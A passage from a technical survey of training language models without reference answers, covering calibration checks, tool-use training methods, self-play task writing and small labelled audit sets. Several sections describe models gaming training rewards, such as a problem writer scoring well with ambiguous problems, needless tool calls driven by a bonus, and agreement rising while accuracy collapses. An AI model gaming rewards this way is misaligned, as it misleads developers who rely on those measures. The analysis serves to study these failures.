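Some references are calibrated by construction. Kong and colleagues shuffled the options of each multiple-choice question and used a reference that gives every option the same probability. With four shuffled options and one right answer, each position is right 25% of the time, so this reference needs no checking. It reduced calibration error much less than the base models did, because it contains no information about which questions are hard. It also requires a list of options that is known to include the right answer.

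### Probabilities that fit together

A developer can also check whether a single model's probabilities contradict each other. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and the probability that two things both happen should equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

Correcting a contradiction improves a model's confidence estimates slightly. Suppose a model gives a statement a confidence of 0.9 and its negation 0.3, which add up to 1.2. The closest consistent pair is 0.8 and 0.2. If the statement is true, the summed Brier loss on the pair falls from 0.10 to 0.08, and if it is false, from 1.30 to 1.28. The loss falls by 0.02 either way, for the same reason as in the investment example. According to Kong and colleagues, Mohri and colleagues (2025) used this kind of projection to make a model's answers to rewordings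 of a question more consistent.

Probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be badly wrong. For example, three models might each favour the right side of a statement 60% of the time, or have no preference.

| Probabilities for the favoured side and its negation | Sum | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 |
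| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

All three models pass the consistency check perfectly, but the first is overconfident by 30 points and does worse than the model that always outputs 0.5. Rewarding consistency would not correct the first model's overconfidence, and a model that always outputs 0.5 would earn the same reward.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tested a range of language-model forecasters and found a strong correlation between their average consistency scores and their Brier scores. Some checks on conditional probabilities tracked accuracy especially well. Consistency therefore seems to be a rough guide to which of several forecasters to trust before the outcomes are known.

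The correlation is weaker evidence for training on consistency. More capable models may be better at both logic and forecasting, in which case making a weak forecaster consistent wouldn't give it a stronger one's knowledge. As the paper points out, the Brier score also depends on how recent a model's training data is, so a stronger model can score worse than a weaker one.

### Errors a model makes every time

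Checking agreement between samples can reveal unstable answers. A calibrated reference can correct confidence that is too high or too low on average, and consistency checks can correct probabilities that contradict each other. All three methods may miss an error that the model makes every time.

Suppose a model says "Australia" in 19 of 20 answers to the Eiffel Tower question. Agreement is 95%, and semantic entropy is only 0.20. The base model learned from much of the same text and may give the answer an equally high probability. If the model gives 0.95 to the claim and 0.05 to its negation, the two probabilities add up to 1. The model might produce exactly the same numbers for "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Any rule that computes confidence from these numbers alone would then give both answers the same confidence. Questions with no correct answer raise a similar problem, since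 the label-free methods that Canavan and colleagues tested gave political claims scores much like those for maths.

Reference answers to other questions would correct the average confidence. If answers with 95% agreement were right 80% of the time in a labelled sample, the developer could lower the confidence of all such answers to 80%. The model would then be calibrated on the group, but "Australia" and "Paris" would still get the same confidence. A search could separate them, because the passage it finds about the ironworks doesn't come from the model's weights.

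## Teaching tool use without reference answers

A tool returns information from outside the model, such as a passage, a number or an error message, which developers can use as a training signal. Using a tool well takes three skills: forming a valid call, choosing when to call, and judging the output. For the Eiffel Tower question, the model has to write a query the search engine accepts, decide to search for this answer but not for the capital of France, and notice when a passage about the tower's paint doesn't answer the question. Training on a signal that improves one of these skills may not improve the others.

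### Keeping calls that make text easier to predict

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early method, took its training signal from ordinary web text. It taught GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to use a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine and a question-answering system.

1. A person writes a few examples of calls to each tool.
2. Prompted with these, the model inserts possible calls into web text.
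3. A program runs the calls and keeps those whose results make the next few words of the text easier to predict.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the text with these calls and results included.

To apply the filter, the program measures the model's loss on the text after the call,

L = −Σ_j w_j ln p(x_j | everything before it),

where x_j is the j-th token after the call. The weights w_j add up to 1 and reach zero after five tokens. Let L⁺ be the loss when the model sees the call and its result, and L⁻ the loss when it sees no call, or the call without its result, whichever is lower. The program keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ is at least a threshold τ. Including the call without its result in the comparison stops a call from passing merely because its wording gives a hint.

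Suppose a web page names the Forges de Pompey as the source of the tower's iron, and the model inserts a search just before the name. The model gives each of the next five tokens a probability of 0.1 without the search and 0.8 with its result. The loss falls by 2.08, from 2.30 to 0.22, so the call passes a threshold of 1. If the model had already given each token a probability of 0.7, the loss would have fallen by only 0.13, and the program would have dropped the call. Much like the tool rule, the filter keeps a call only if it helps this particular model enough.

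Some useless calls still pass. In a text about a "fast train to success", the model searched for "Fast train success" and got an unrelated passage about a rock song called "Fast Train", which still lowered the loss by 0.92.

The method needs no labelled questions, but it uses the text in place of a reference answer. If a web page wrongly names Australia, the filter keeps a search that returns "Australia" and probably rejects one that correctly returns the ironworks. The method also relies on reference answers indirectly, because the developers of its question-answering tool had fine-tuned that tool on Natural Questions.

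Schick and colleagues tested how well the model chose when to call a tool by varying how readily it could start a call. They used T-REx, in which the model supplies the fact missing from a short statement, and WebQuestions, a set of factual questions.

| When the model may call a tool | T-REx calls | T-REx accuracy | WebQuestions calls | WebQuestions accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 34.9% | 0% | 18.9% |
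| If a call is the most probable next step | 40.3% | 47.8% | 8.5% | 19.3% |
| If a call is among the ten most probable | 98.1% | 53.5% | 100% | 26.3% |

In the middle setting, the model showed some skill at choosing when to call. It got 44.3% right on the T-REx statements where it chose not to call, compared with 34.9% on all of them without tools, so it tended to skip calls on the easier statements. But it called too rarely, and accuracy was higher when it called almost every time. The main results use that last setting, in which GPT-J beat the much larger GPT-3 on T-REx (53.5% compared with 39.8%). They show that the tools help, but provide little evidence about how well the model chooses when to call.

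Schick and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores how much computation a call takes. They set τ for each tool to get enough training examples. A developer who wanted fewer calls could raise τ for tools that take more computation. The researchers compared Toolformer with models that had no tool training, some of them larger, but not with a model trained on labelled calls.

### Training on the model's own tool traces

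A developer can also let the model attempt questions with tools and train it on the attempts that worked. Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, using Llama-3-8B with a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine and a translator. A prompt described the tools but gave no examples of their use. The model answered training questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its own traces, the records of its reasoning, tool calls and their results.

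Luo and colleagues kept a trace only if its final answer matched the reference answer, so "without demonstrations" means the method needs no examples of good calls, but it still needs labels. They compared three ways of choosing from the correct traces. For each, the table gives the share of validation questions on which the model called a tool and the model's accuracy.

| Training | TriviaQA calls | TriviaQA accuracy | PopQA calls | PopQA accuracy |
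|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no tools | – | 77.9% | – | 31.6% |
| None, tools available | 14.5% | 75.8% | 36.2% | 34.2% |
| Correct traces with tool calls | 67.0% | 65.9% | 84.8% | 35.0% |
| Correct traces of both kinds | 6.6% | 75.9% | 34.7% | 35.7% |
| Correct traces without tool calls | 1.5% | 77.6% | 9.6% | 33.6% |

Training only on traces with tool calls made the model call tools far more often, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by ten points. A correct answer doesn't show that the model needed the call, only that the call did no harm. For example, if the model already knows the capital of France but searches anyway, the trace still passes the filter and becomes an example of when to search. Including traces without calls in the training data largely corrected this.

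On the PopQA test questions, the model trained on both kinds of trace scored 3.7 points higher than the original model without tools. Giving the original model the tools raised its score by 1.5 points, so training added the other 2.2.

Luo and colleagues also tried DPO on pairs in which the model was right with tools and wrong without them. These pairs approximate the tool label, but every one of them favours using a tool, so the model can't learn from them to answer without one. Compared with prompting with tools, this training raised test accuracy by 0.4 points on PopQA and lowered it by 1.1 points on TriviaQA.

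The study also measured whether calls ran and whether they made the question answerable. When the original model used tools on PopQA, 99.4% of its calls ran, but the answerable rate was only 37.8%. A search engine accepts almost any query, so rewarding successful calls would mean rewarding something the model could already do. On GSM8K, where a calculator rejects a badly written formula, 72.3% of calls ran, so the model would have had more to gain from a reward for valid calls.

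### Predicting whether a call will work

An agent can't always try several tool calls and keep the best. If it tries eight payment calls to find one that works, it may pay eight times. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the result of a call before making it, a method they call dynamics modelling (DyMo).

1. The developer fine-tunes the model on requests paired with correct calls, and on logs of earlier calls paired with their results. Each result begins with a marker for "pass" or "error".
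2. In reinforcement learning, a call that passes earns 1 and one that fails earns 0. The model also keeps learning to predict the results.
3. In use, the model writes several possible calls, predicts the result of each, and makes only the one it considers most likely to pass.

For example, a user might ask for the humidity in Miami over the next seven days. A call that sets the number of days to 7 passes, while one that sets it to −7 produces an error. The model can learn to expect that error and discard the call without making it.

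DyMo still uses labels, since its first step uses correct calls and the verdicts come from the checker of BFCL-V2, a benchmark of tool calls. The experiments therefore show what prediction adds to labelled calls, not whether it can replace them. Fine-tuning on correct calls alone gave an overall score of 66.5%, and adding the logs raised it to 73.9%. On a smaller test set after reinforcement learning, the model trained without prediction scored 80.2%, and the model trained with prediction at both stages scored 86.7%.

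Most of the gain from the logs came from requests that none of the available tools could satisfy. The model correctly made no call on 76.3% of these requests, up from 58.1%. Recognizing that no tool fits a request is part of knowing when to call one, but it is separate from judging whether the model could answer from memory.

The model was better at predicting results than at producing good calls. After fine-tuning, it predicted pass or error correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing the more common outcome. Guo and colleagues used these predictions to have the model decline a request if no candidate call had more than a 92% predicted chance of passing. They chose that threshold by comparing precision with the rate of refusal.

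| Candidate calls per request | Requests refused | Calls made that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | about 94.5% |
| 64 | 13.3% | about 94.5% |

With 64 candidates, the model therefore made a correct call on about 82% of requests and a wrong one on about 5%. When it had to choose a candidate every time, it was right on about 88% and wrong on about 12%. Letting it refuse therefore loses about six correct calls per hundred requests and avoids about seven wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong call does at least about as much harm as a correct one does good. A mistaken payment easily meets this condition. Guo and colleagues also found that the model rejected many calls that would have passed, probably because the growing number of successful calls unbalanced its training data.

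A developer without a checker could still train on the error messages of a live tool, which need no annotation. These would catch the request for −7 days, but not a request for the humidity in Orlando, which runs without error and returns correct data that the user didn't ask for. DyMo also makes its predictions before the tool replies, so they don't test whether the model can recognise a misleading passage in the reply.

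### Using code to check a vote

A tool's output can also improve the pseudo-labels a developer gets by majority voting. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes T³RL, a method for maths problems. The model writes 64 solutions, and a verifier, usually a second small model, translates each solution's calculations into a Python program. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets, for example, five votes instead of one.

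Suppose nine of 15 solutions reach a wrong answer and six reach the right one. The code confirms one of the wrong solutions and three of the right ones, and each confirmed solution counts as five votes. The wrong answer then gets 8 + 5 = 13 votes and the right one gets 3 + 15 = 18, so the right answer wins even though fewer solutions reached it. If the code had confirmed only one right solution, the wrong answer would have won 13 to 10.

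T³RL did better than plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. Each model gained between 1.5 and 2.9 points on average.

| Source of the pseudo-labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 7.7% |
| Plain vote | 15.8% |
| Vote, with the model checking its own solutions in code | 16.7% |
| Vote, with a small coding model checking without running code | 18.3% |
| Vote, with the same coding model running code | 20.8% |

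About half of the five-point gain over plain voting came from having a second model read the solutions, and the rest came from running code. On AIME, five points is one and a half problems. The verifier judged only about 73% to 75% of solutions correctly, which explains why giving confirmed solutions extra votes worked better than discarding all unconfirmed ones. An even smaller verifier could make the pseudo-labels less stable than a plain vote.

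The method also worked on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. A solver program checked whether each solution fitted the clues. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while plain voting lowered it to 48.6%. The solver is a much stronger check than translating the model's own arithmetic into code, because it tests the answer against the puzzle itself. If every solution to a maths problem mistakes a diameter for a radius, code that follows those solutions will make the same mistake and confirm them all.

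T³RL trains a model using a verifier that runs code. The model doesn't run code itself, so it doesn't learn to use tools, and its accuracy measures how well it solves problems unaided. When the researchers let the model call the code tool and rewarded agreement, accuracy fell. They suggest that agreement is a poor signal here because it mixes errors in reasoning with errors in writing code. The experiments compare T³RL with plain voting, not with training on reference answers.

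### When every sample finds the same false page

The T³RL paper suggests extending the method to retrieval, but a search engine is a weaker check than a calculator because it returns what people have written. If a popular page is wrong, every sample may retrieve the same mistake. The following example is hypothetical because the reported tests used only code and a logic solver.

Suppose the top search result for the Eiffel Tower question wrongly names Australia as the source of the iron. Of 64 answers, 50 repeat this and 14 name the Forges de Pompey. The verifier uses the same search engine, finds the same page and confirms all 50 wrong answers. With five votes for each confirmed answer, Australia wins by 250 votes to 14, compared with 50 to 14 without the check. The check makes the error look more certain but adds no evidence, because it relies on the same page as the 50 answers.

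Searching a different collection would help if its mistakes were independent of the first collection's, but web pages often copy each other. The model would need to compare sources and notice when one has no basis for its claim. None of the four signals in this section teaches it to do that. This is a serious gap for search agents, because Xuan and colleagues found them to be overconfident.

### Agents that write their own tasks

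Self-play can remove the need for an existing question set as well as for reference answers. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained two copies of a model, one to write problems and the other to solve them with a code tool.

1. The problem writer proposes a problem, and the solver answers it ten times.
2. The writer's reward is highest when half of the answers agree. It also earns a bonus for each tool call the solver makes, up to four, and loses some reward for repeating itself.
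3. After training the writer, the developer has it produce a large pool of problems and keeps those on which between about 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree.
4. The solver trains on these, with its most common answer as the pseudo-label. Problems with less agreement count for less.
5. The two copies repeat the process, starting from the improved solver.

If a share p of the answers agree, the part of the writer's reward that depends on agreement is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. It is 1 when five answers in ten agree and 0.2 when nine do. It is meant to favor problems at the edge of the solver's ability, but a badly worded problem can score just as well. If a problem asks how many days there are between Monday and Friday, half of the answers might be three and half four, depending on what the solver counts. The writer would score 1, and the solver would learn to prefer one reading of an ambiguous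 question.

Over three rounds of training, Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on seven sets of maths problems rose from 49.2% without tools to 58.2% with them, which Xia and colleagues report as an 18% relative improvement. The untrained model already scored 53.2% when it could run code, so training added five points. These are also peak scores, which a developer can find only with reference answers. Xia and colleagues compare their method with other self-improving methods, but not with a solver trained on reference answers.

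The number of tool calls per problem rose from 1.65 in the first round to 2.60 in the third. Xia and colleagues take this as evidence that the problems depended more on tools. But the writer earns a bonus for calls, and the solver isn't penalized for them, so the writer could also earn more with problems that prompt needless calls. Tang and colleagues saw a similar excess in search agents rewarded only for correct answers. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer could run the solver on the same problems without the code tool. If its answers stayed the same, the extra calls were probably wasted.

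The bonus seemed to help accuracy. Without it, the average maths score was 48.7%, below the untrained model's score with the tool. Rewarding tool use can therefore help when a model calls its tools too rarely, but it doesn't teach the model when to stop calling them.

### Search questions built from their answers

Search agents need problems that code can't check. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) choose the answer first and have the model write a question for it, which avoids relying on a vote.

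1. A program draws an answer, such as "Forges de Pompey", from a prepared list.
2. The model, acting as the proposer, searches for facts about it and writes a question.
3. The program rejects a question if it is very short or contains the answer, or if the proposer didn't search.
4. The same model, acting as the solver, tries the question without searching. It sees the proposer's search results, mixed with some unrelated documents, and the program discards the question if the solver gets it wrong.
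5. The solver then attempts the remaining questions several times using its own searches. It earns 1 for each answer that a judge model matches to the original, and the proposer's reward is the share of attempts that fail.

Without step 4, the proposer could win by writing questions that don't lead to the stored answer. Lu and colleagues describe the method as needing no supervision, but the stored answers serve as reference answers, as the secret words do in Taboo.

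Training on self-written questions reportedly improves results on a range of search benchmarks, both when starting from scratch and when continuing from earlier reinforcement learning. The gains in the continued runs suggest that such questions can add to ordinary training, but don't show that they can replace it. The benchmarks score final answers, so they combine writing queries, deciding when to search and reading the results into one measure. A model might improve by writing better queries while still being just as likely to accept false information from a page.

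The check in step 4 has the same weakness. It tests whether the proposer's documents lead to the stored answer, not whether the documents are true. It can also pass a question with several correct answers. For example, if the question is to name an ironworks near Nancy, the documents may mention only the Forges de Pompey. A solver that finds another ironworks there through its own search is then marked wrong, and the proposer earns a higher reward.

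Because the proposer has to search before it writes a question, the training set also leans towards questions that need a search. It has few questions like "What is the capital of France?", which the model should answer from memory. To teach the model when not to search, a developer would have to add such questions and penalise unnecessary searches.

A low success rate can also make a simple task look demanding. *SearchMaster* (2026) criticises self-play methods that measure difficulty in this way, because the rate doesn't show whether a question needs more than a shallow lookup. Suppose the answer to a question is the number of furnaces at an obscure ironworks, and only one page gives it. The solver might fail four times in five because the search engine rarely returns that page, so the proposer receives a reward of 0.8. But the solver needs only one successful search, and matching a number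 is easy. A proposer trained on this reward could produce many such questions and few that require the solver to combine evidence. *SearchMaster* instead makes evidence gathering, task difficulty and the balance of tool use separate parts of the game.

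## Checking the trained model with a small labelled sample

Label-free training produces its own measures of progress, such as the share of a model's answers that agree. These can improve while the model gets worse, as happened in the collapses described by Ding and by He and colleagues. If agreement rises from 60% to 95%, accuracy may have risen to 75% or fallen to 40%, and the developer can't tell which from agreement alone. Finding out requires an audit set, a small set of questions with reference answers that is used only to check the trained model.

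### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 200 audit questions and gets 80% of them right. If a share p of n answers is right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

Here the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 74.5% and 85.5%, which is low enough to show that the model is overconfident. With 20 questions, the margin is about 18 points, and a calibrated model could easily get the same result. The table shows how often an audit would rule out 90% accuracy if the true accuracy were 80%.

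| Audit questions | Margin at 80% accuracy | Chance of ruling out 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.5 points | 9% |
| 50 | 11.1 points | 42% |
| 100 | 7.8 points | 73% |
| 200 | 5.5 points | 97% |
| 500 | 3.5 points | over 99% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and a margin of 2 points takes about 1,500. The formula is unreliable for small samples with accuracy near 0% or 100%. If all 20 answers are right, the formula gives a margin of zero, although a model with 86% accuracy would get all 20 right about 5% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this problem.

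These sizes apply to each group of answers that the developer wants to judge separately. If 200 answers are spread evenly over ten levels of confidence, each level has only 20. The audit questions should also be a random sample of those the model will be asked, because a larger sample doesn't correct for unrepresentative questions.

### Why small samples inflate calibration error

Expected calibration error ignores the direction of each bin's gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers, spread evenly over ten bins with confidences of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Its measured calibration error will average about 7 points, or about 2 points with 2,000 answers. An audit of 200 questions with ten bins therefore couldn't confirm an error as low as the 3 points that Damani and colleagues reported for RLCR on HotpotQA.

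Using fewer bins reduces this bias but can hide errors that cancel within a bin. Simulating a perfectly calibrated model is more informative. The developer keeps the stated confidences, randomly marks each answer right with probability equal to its confidence, computes the calibration error, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the model's actual error is no higher than most of the simulated errors, the audit provides little evidence of miscalibration.

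The developer can also subtract the expected noise. For a bin with n answers, stated confidence c and a share p correct, the corrected squared gap is

(c − p)² − p(1 − p)/(n − 1).

If 16 of 20 answers given at 90% confidence are right, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.0100. Subtracting the estimated sampling variance of 0.0084 leaves 0.0016, so chance could account for most of the apparent error. The Brier loss avoids this bias because it has no bins.

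### Combining a few labels with many model judgments

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that can make a small audit more precise. A grader model judges a large number of unlabelled answers, and the audit set measures how far its judgments are off on average. The accuracy estimate is

(share of unlabelled answers the grader accepts) + (share of audit answers that are right − share of audit answers the grader accepts).

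Suppose the grader accepts 88% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. It also accepts 88% of the 200 audit answers, but only 80% of the 200 are correct. Subtracting this 8-point gap gives an estimate of 88 − 8 = 80%. The audit alone would have given the same estimate, but the margin of error of the combined estimate depends on the quality of the grader.

| Grader | Wrongly accepted, share of all answers | Wrongly rejected, share of all answers | Margin |
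|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.5 points |
| Good | 9% | 1% | 4.3 points |
| Poor | 14% | 6% | 6.1 points |

The good grader narrows the margin as much as about 130 extra reference answers would. The poor grader widens it unless the developer gives its judgments less weight. The model's own stated confidence can replace the grader's judgments, but if that confidence is 90% for every answer, the margin stays at 5.5 points. The method requires an audit set drawn at random from the same questions and a grader that was not trained on the audit labels.

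### Choosing when to stop training

Label-free training often improves a model and then makes it worse, so results depend on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, the developer keeps. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) trained models with rewards for certainty, short answers or both. All the label-free methods eventually collapsed, so the researchers stopped each run at its highest accuracy on validation questions. Measuring that accuracy required reference answers, which the rewards did not use. The table gives overall accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

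| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 42.7% | 41.0% |
| Correct answers | 51.0% | 62.6% |
| Short answers | 52.7% | 63.1% |

A reward that ignores whether the answer is right did slightly better than one based on reference answers. Zhang and colleagues limited responses to about 4,000 tokens and suspect the length penalty helped the models finish within that limit. If so, much of the gain may have come from completing answers rather than better mathematics.

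Researchers disagree about whether to report peak scores. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines its goal as the best score any checkpoint reaches. Shrivastava and colleagues consider it unfair to report only a label-free method's peak score, because a developer can't assume that a good enough validation set exists. Their objection is stronger when the peak is brief, as it was in their failed attempts to reproduce ICM.

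Choosing the highest-scoring of many checkpoints also inflates its score. If 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors on 200 questions are independent, the highest score will average about 76%. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same errors, so the inflation is smaller in practice. The developer still needs separate questions for choosing a checkpoint and for auditing it.

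Without labels, a developer can fix the number of training steps in advance, perhaps using a labelled dataset on another subject. They can also stop training if the reward suddenly jumps or the model starts giving the same answer to different questions. The model's entropy is a less reliable guide. In experiments by He and colleagues, two base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner. None of these signs would show that a model has settled on varied, plausible wrong answers.

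Labels can also be used in less obvious ways, such as to choose settings. Canavan and colleagues had their probes read the model layer where CCS worked best on GSM8K, and they needed reference answers to find that layer.

### A fair comparison with ground-truth training

To find out what label-free training adds, a developer can start with one model and compare at least three ways of improving it.

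1. Label-free training on a set of questions.
2. Ground-truth training on the same questions.
3. No label-free training, with the labels that would have gone into the audit set spent on training or recalibration instead.

The third option is a demanding test because a small labelled sample is enough to correct stated confidence. If a model is right 80% of the time when it states 90% confidence, the developer can replace 90% with 80% wherever it appears. Label-free training that only closes this gap does no more than the developer could do with 200 labels. But this adjustment can't improve how the model ranks its answers by confidence or decides when to search.

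The developer can't use the same labels to adjust the model and to test the adjustment. They can divide the 200 questions into five groups, fit the adjustment on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has served as the test.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* warns that gains can come from spurious rewards, which have no real connection to correctness. Another training run with random rewards would help show how much of the improvement depends on a meaningful reward.

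The runs should have the same limit on answer length and the same total compute. If majority voting samples 64 answers per question and ground-truth training samples eight, majority voting generates eight times as many answers in the same number of steps. The developer should also repeat each run with several random seeds and count how many collapse. Zhang and colleagues give no scores for runs that got worse from the start, so their tables don't show how much accuracy a developer could lose.

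The check should cover more than one training set size, because the near-tie that Shrivastava and colleagues found on small training sets disappeared on larger ones. It should also include harder questions, questions on other subjects and questions with no answer, where label-free methods can be overconfident.

All the models should answer the same audit questions, which makes differences easier to detect. Suppose one model gets 80% of 200 questions right and another gets 75%. If they answered separate sets of questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8.2 points. If they answered the same questions, and the first got 20 right that the second missed while the second got 10 right that the first missed, the margin would be 5.3 points, so the five-point lead could still be due to chance.

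The developer needs to report accuracy, calibration, selective accuracy and tool calls together, because a gain in calibration, for example, can hide a loss in selective accuracy. To judge tool use, the developer can run each question with search turned off, with search required, and with the model free to choose. If the model chose to search on 60 questions but answered 40 of them correctly with search turned off, most of its searches were probably unnecessary. Repeating the runs would reduce the effect of lucky answers.

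### How far a few labels go in mixed training

Developers can also train on a few labelled questions and many unlabelled ones, but simply combining them may achieve little. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested such mixtures on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training questions | Average maths accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled, best method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, simple mixtures | 39.2–40.0% |
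| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TRAPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TRAPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% |

The 1,000 labelled questions worked better than 45,000 unlabelled ones. The paper emphasises that TRAPO matched full training with about a tenth of the labels, but training on 4,000 labelled questions alone came within 2.4 points of training on 45,000.

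TRAPO uses the labelled questions to select unlabelled ones for training. After each pass through the data, it records the share of right answers to each labelled question and the share of answers that match the majority vote on each unlabelled one. It selects the unlabelled questions whose shares change most like those of the labelled ones. This can't exclude every wrong majority. For example, if the average share on labelled questions goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.6, and a wrong answer's share goes from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8, the similarity score is 0.999 out of 1. On average, though, the method seems to work. The tenth of the questions with the highest similarity scores had over 40% higher accuracy than the tenth with the lowest.

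Training on unlabelled questions from other subjects can lower a model's maths score. When Yang and colleagues added 1,000 of them to 1,000 labelled maths problems, the simple mixtures scored between 35.2% and 38.6% on maths, below the 39.4% from the labelled problems alone. TRAPO scored 41.0%, close to the 41.9% from 2,000 labelled problems.

A developer who can choose which questions to label may get more from each label. Wang and colleagues tested this with labels for 20% of the questions. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

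| Source of labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% labelled, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Chosen 20% labelled, reliable votes kept | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All labelled | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random sample of questions and using majority votes for the rest was barely better than majority voting alone. Training on only the labelled questions worked better than training on both, so the wrong votes had cancelled the benefit of the labels. Deliberately choosing which questions to label closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between majority voting and labelling every question.

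CARE trains two small classifiers on the labels collected so far. One estimates whether a majority vote is right, and training keeps the most reliable votes. For each remaining question, the other estimates how much a label would change the training signal. The developer labels the questions with the highest estimates and drops the rest.

To measure this change, Wang and colleagues compare the answers' GRPO-scaled rewards with and without the label. Suppose five of eight answers agree on a wrong result. The change is about 5.7 if the other three are right, but only 2.8 if they are wrong too. Labels are therefore most useful where the model already produces the right answer, but less often than a wrong one.

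Two other studies report good results with far fewer labels. *GeoMin* (2026) uses labelled examples to learn how right and wrong answers differ in the model's internal features, and reports that using 10% of the labels gave better results than full labelling. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a small classifier to recognise valid reasoning, and reports accuracy comparable to using 10 to 15 times as many labels. The main results in all four studies are for accuracy, so a few labels may be less effective for teaching calibration or tool use.

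### When nobody can label the audit set

Sometimes nobody can label even 200 questions. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways humans wouldn't notice. A label-free detector for this could fail without anyone knowing until the failure caused serious harm. In such cases, a developer can look for indirect evidence in three places.

People can label easier questions of the same kind, but success on them may not carry over to harder ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled comparisons between numbers and used it to recognise malicious computer commands. The probe's AUROC on the commands was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Calibration is even harder to infer, because models tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. An audit of easy questions might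 therefore lead the developer to raise the model's confidence when its confidence on hard questions should be lowered. Testing several levels of difficulty would at least show whether the gap between confidence and accuracy grows as the questions get harder.

**Later outcomes.** A developer can record the model's forecasts and score them after the events have happened. The model can't have memorised the answers, but the results may arrive too late to guide training, and this method can't score questions about the past, such as where the ironworks was. Related forecasts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a developer collects 20 forecasts on each of ten events, and errors on the same event have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 forecasts provide about as much evidence as 19 independent questions. The margin is then about as wide as in the 20-question audit.

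A developer can plant questions with known answers in the unlabelled set. To test hedging, they can ask about a tower that doesn't exist. To test search, they can add a page with false claims to the search results and see whether the model repeats them. The planted questions must resemble the real ones closely enough that the model doesn't treat them differently. They also tend to cover facts that somebody already knows, which the model is more likely to have seen in training. A model could be well calibrated on the planted questions and still be overconfident on questions that nobody can answer.
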